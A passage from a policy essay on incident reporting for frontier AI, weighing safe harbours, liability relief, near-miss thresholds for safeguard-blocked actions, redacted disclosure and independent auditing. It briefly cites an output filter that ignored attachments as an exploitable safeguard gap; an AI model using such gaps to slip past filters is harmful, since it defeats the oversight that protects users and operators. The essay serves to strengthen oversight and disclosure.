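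A safe harbour could protect the report while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. American patient-safety law works roughly this way. A hospital can keep its analysis for a patient safety organisation out of court, but an injured patient can still sue using the medical records. For AI, the law might keep a company's root-cause review out of court but still let the court obtain the original logs. The protection should exclude crimes and deliberate violations, as the FAA's does. It should also require prompt reporting, so that a company can't wait to see whether anyone else discovers the incident.

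The federal task force has discussed legal relief, but accounts differ on who would receive it. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes leniency for companies when AI-driven attacks overwhelm their defences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report. Hugging Face might have qualified after July's attack under the relief Geller describes, but only the Shorouk News account suggests that OpenAI might have.

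Another objection is workload. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable accounts. Its members would have to do the reporting, but the problem is real. In the earlier example of near-miss thresholds, recording every blocked action in full meant about 4,100 reports a month. The narrow rule, which left out actions that a later safeguard would have stopped anyway, reduced that to 40.

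A mandatory scheme could use the narrower threshold and ask only for totals of the other blocked actions, so analysts can still calculate failure rates. To meet the deadline, a developer could report the date, the model and the suspected safeguard within days, then add the causes when it knows them, as the EU's code allows. Screening can also be manageable, since the NRC set aside most of its 2024 event reports before detailed analysis.

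A published report could also help attackers. Redaction reduces this risk, because other operators can learn that an output filter ignored attachments without seeing the text that exploited it. But even this short description would help an attacker if other companies' filters had the same gap. The developer should warn affected operators privately and publish only after they have had time to make repairs, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. The redacted report should keep the fields that record which safeguards were on, which had to act and what stopped the event, or it would lose most of its value.

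Companies also worry that they will be punished for candour. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests pairing safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and using independent auditors to detect it. A company would then risk more by hiding an incident than by reporting it. The penalties would work only if auditors could examine logs the company had not chosen to show them.

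A trusted intermediary could reduce several of these problems by receiving full reports, removing identifying details and sending the lessons to everyone who needs them. NASA could do this for aviation because it had technical expertise and no power over pilots' licences. AI has no obvious equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum has the developers' trust but answers to them. The government centre at NIST that would receive voluntary reports has an annual budget of $10 million, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Former officials told the news agency that staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Companies may hesitate to report to a body so close to the government's enforcement plans, and they will have little reason to keep doing so if it publishes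 nothing in return.
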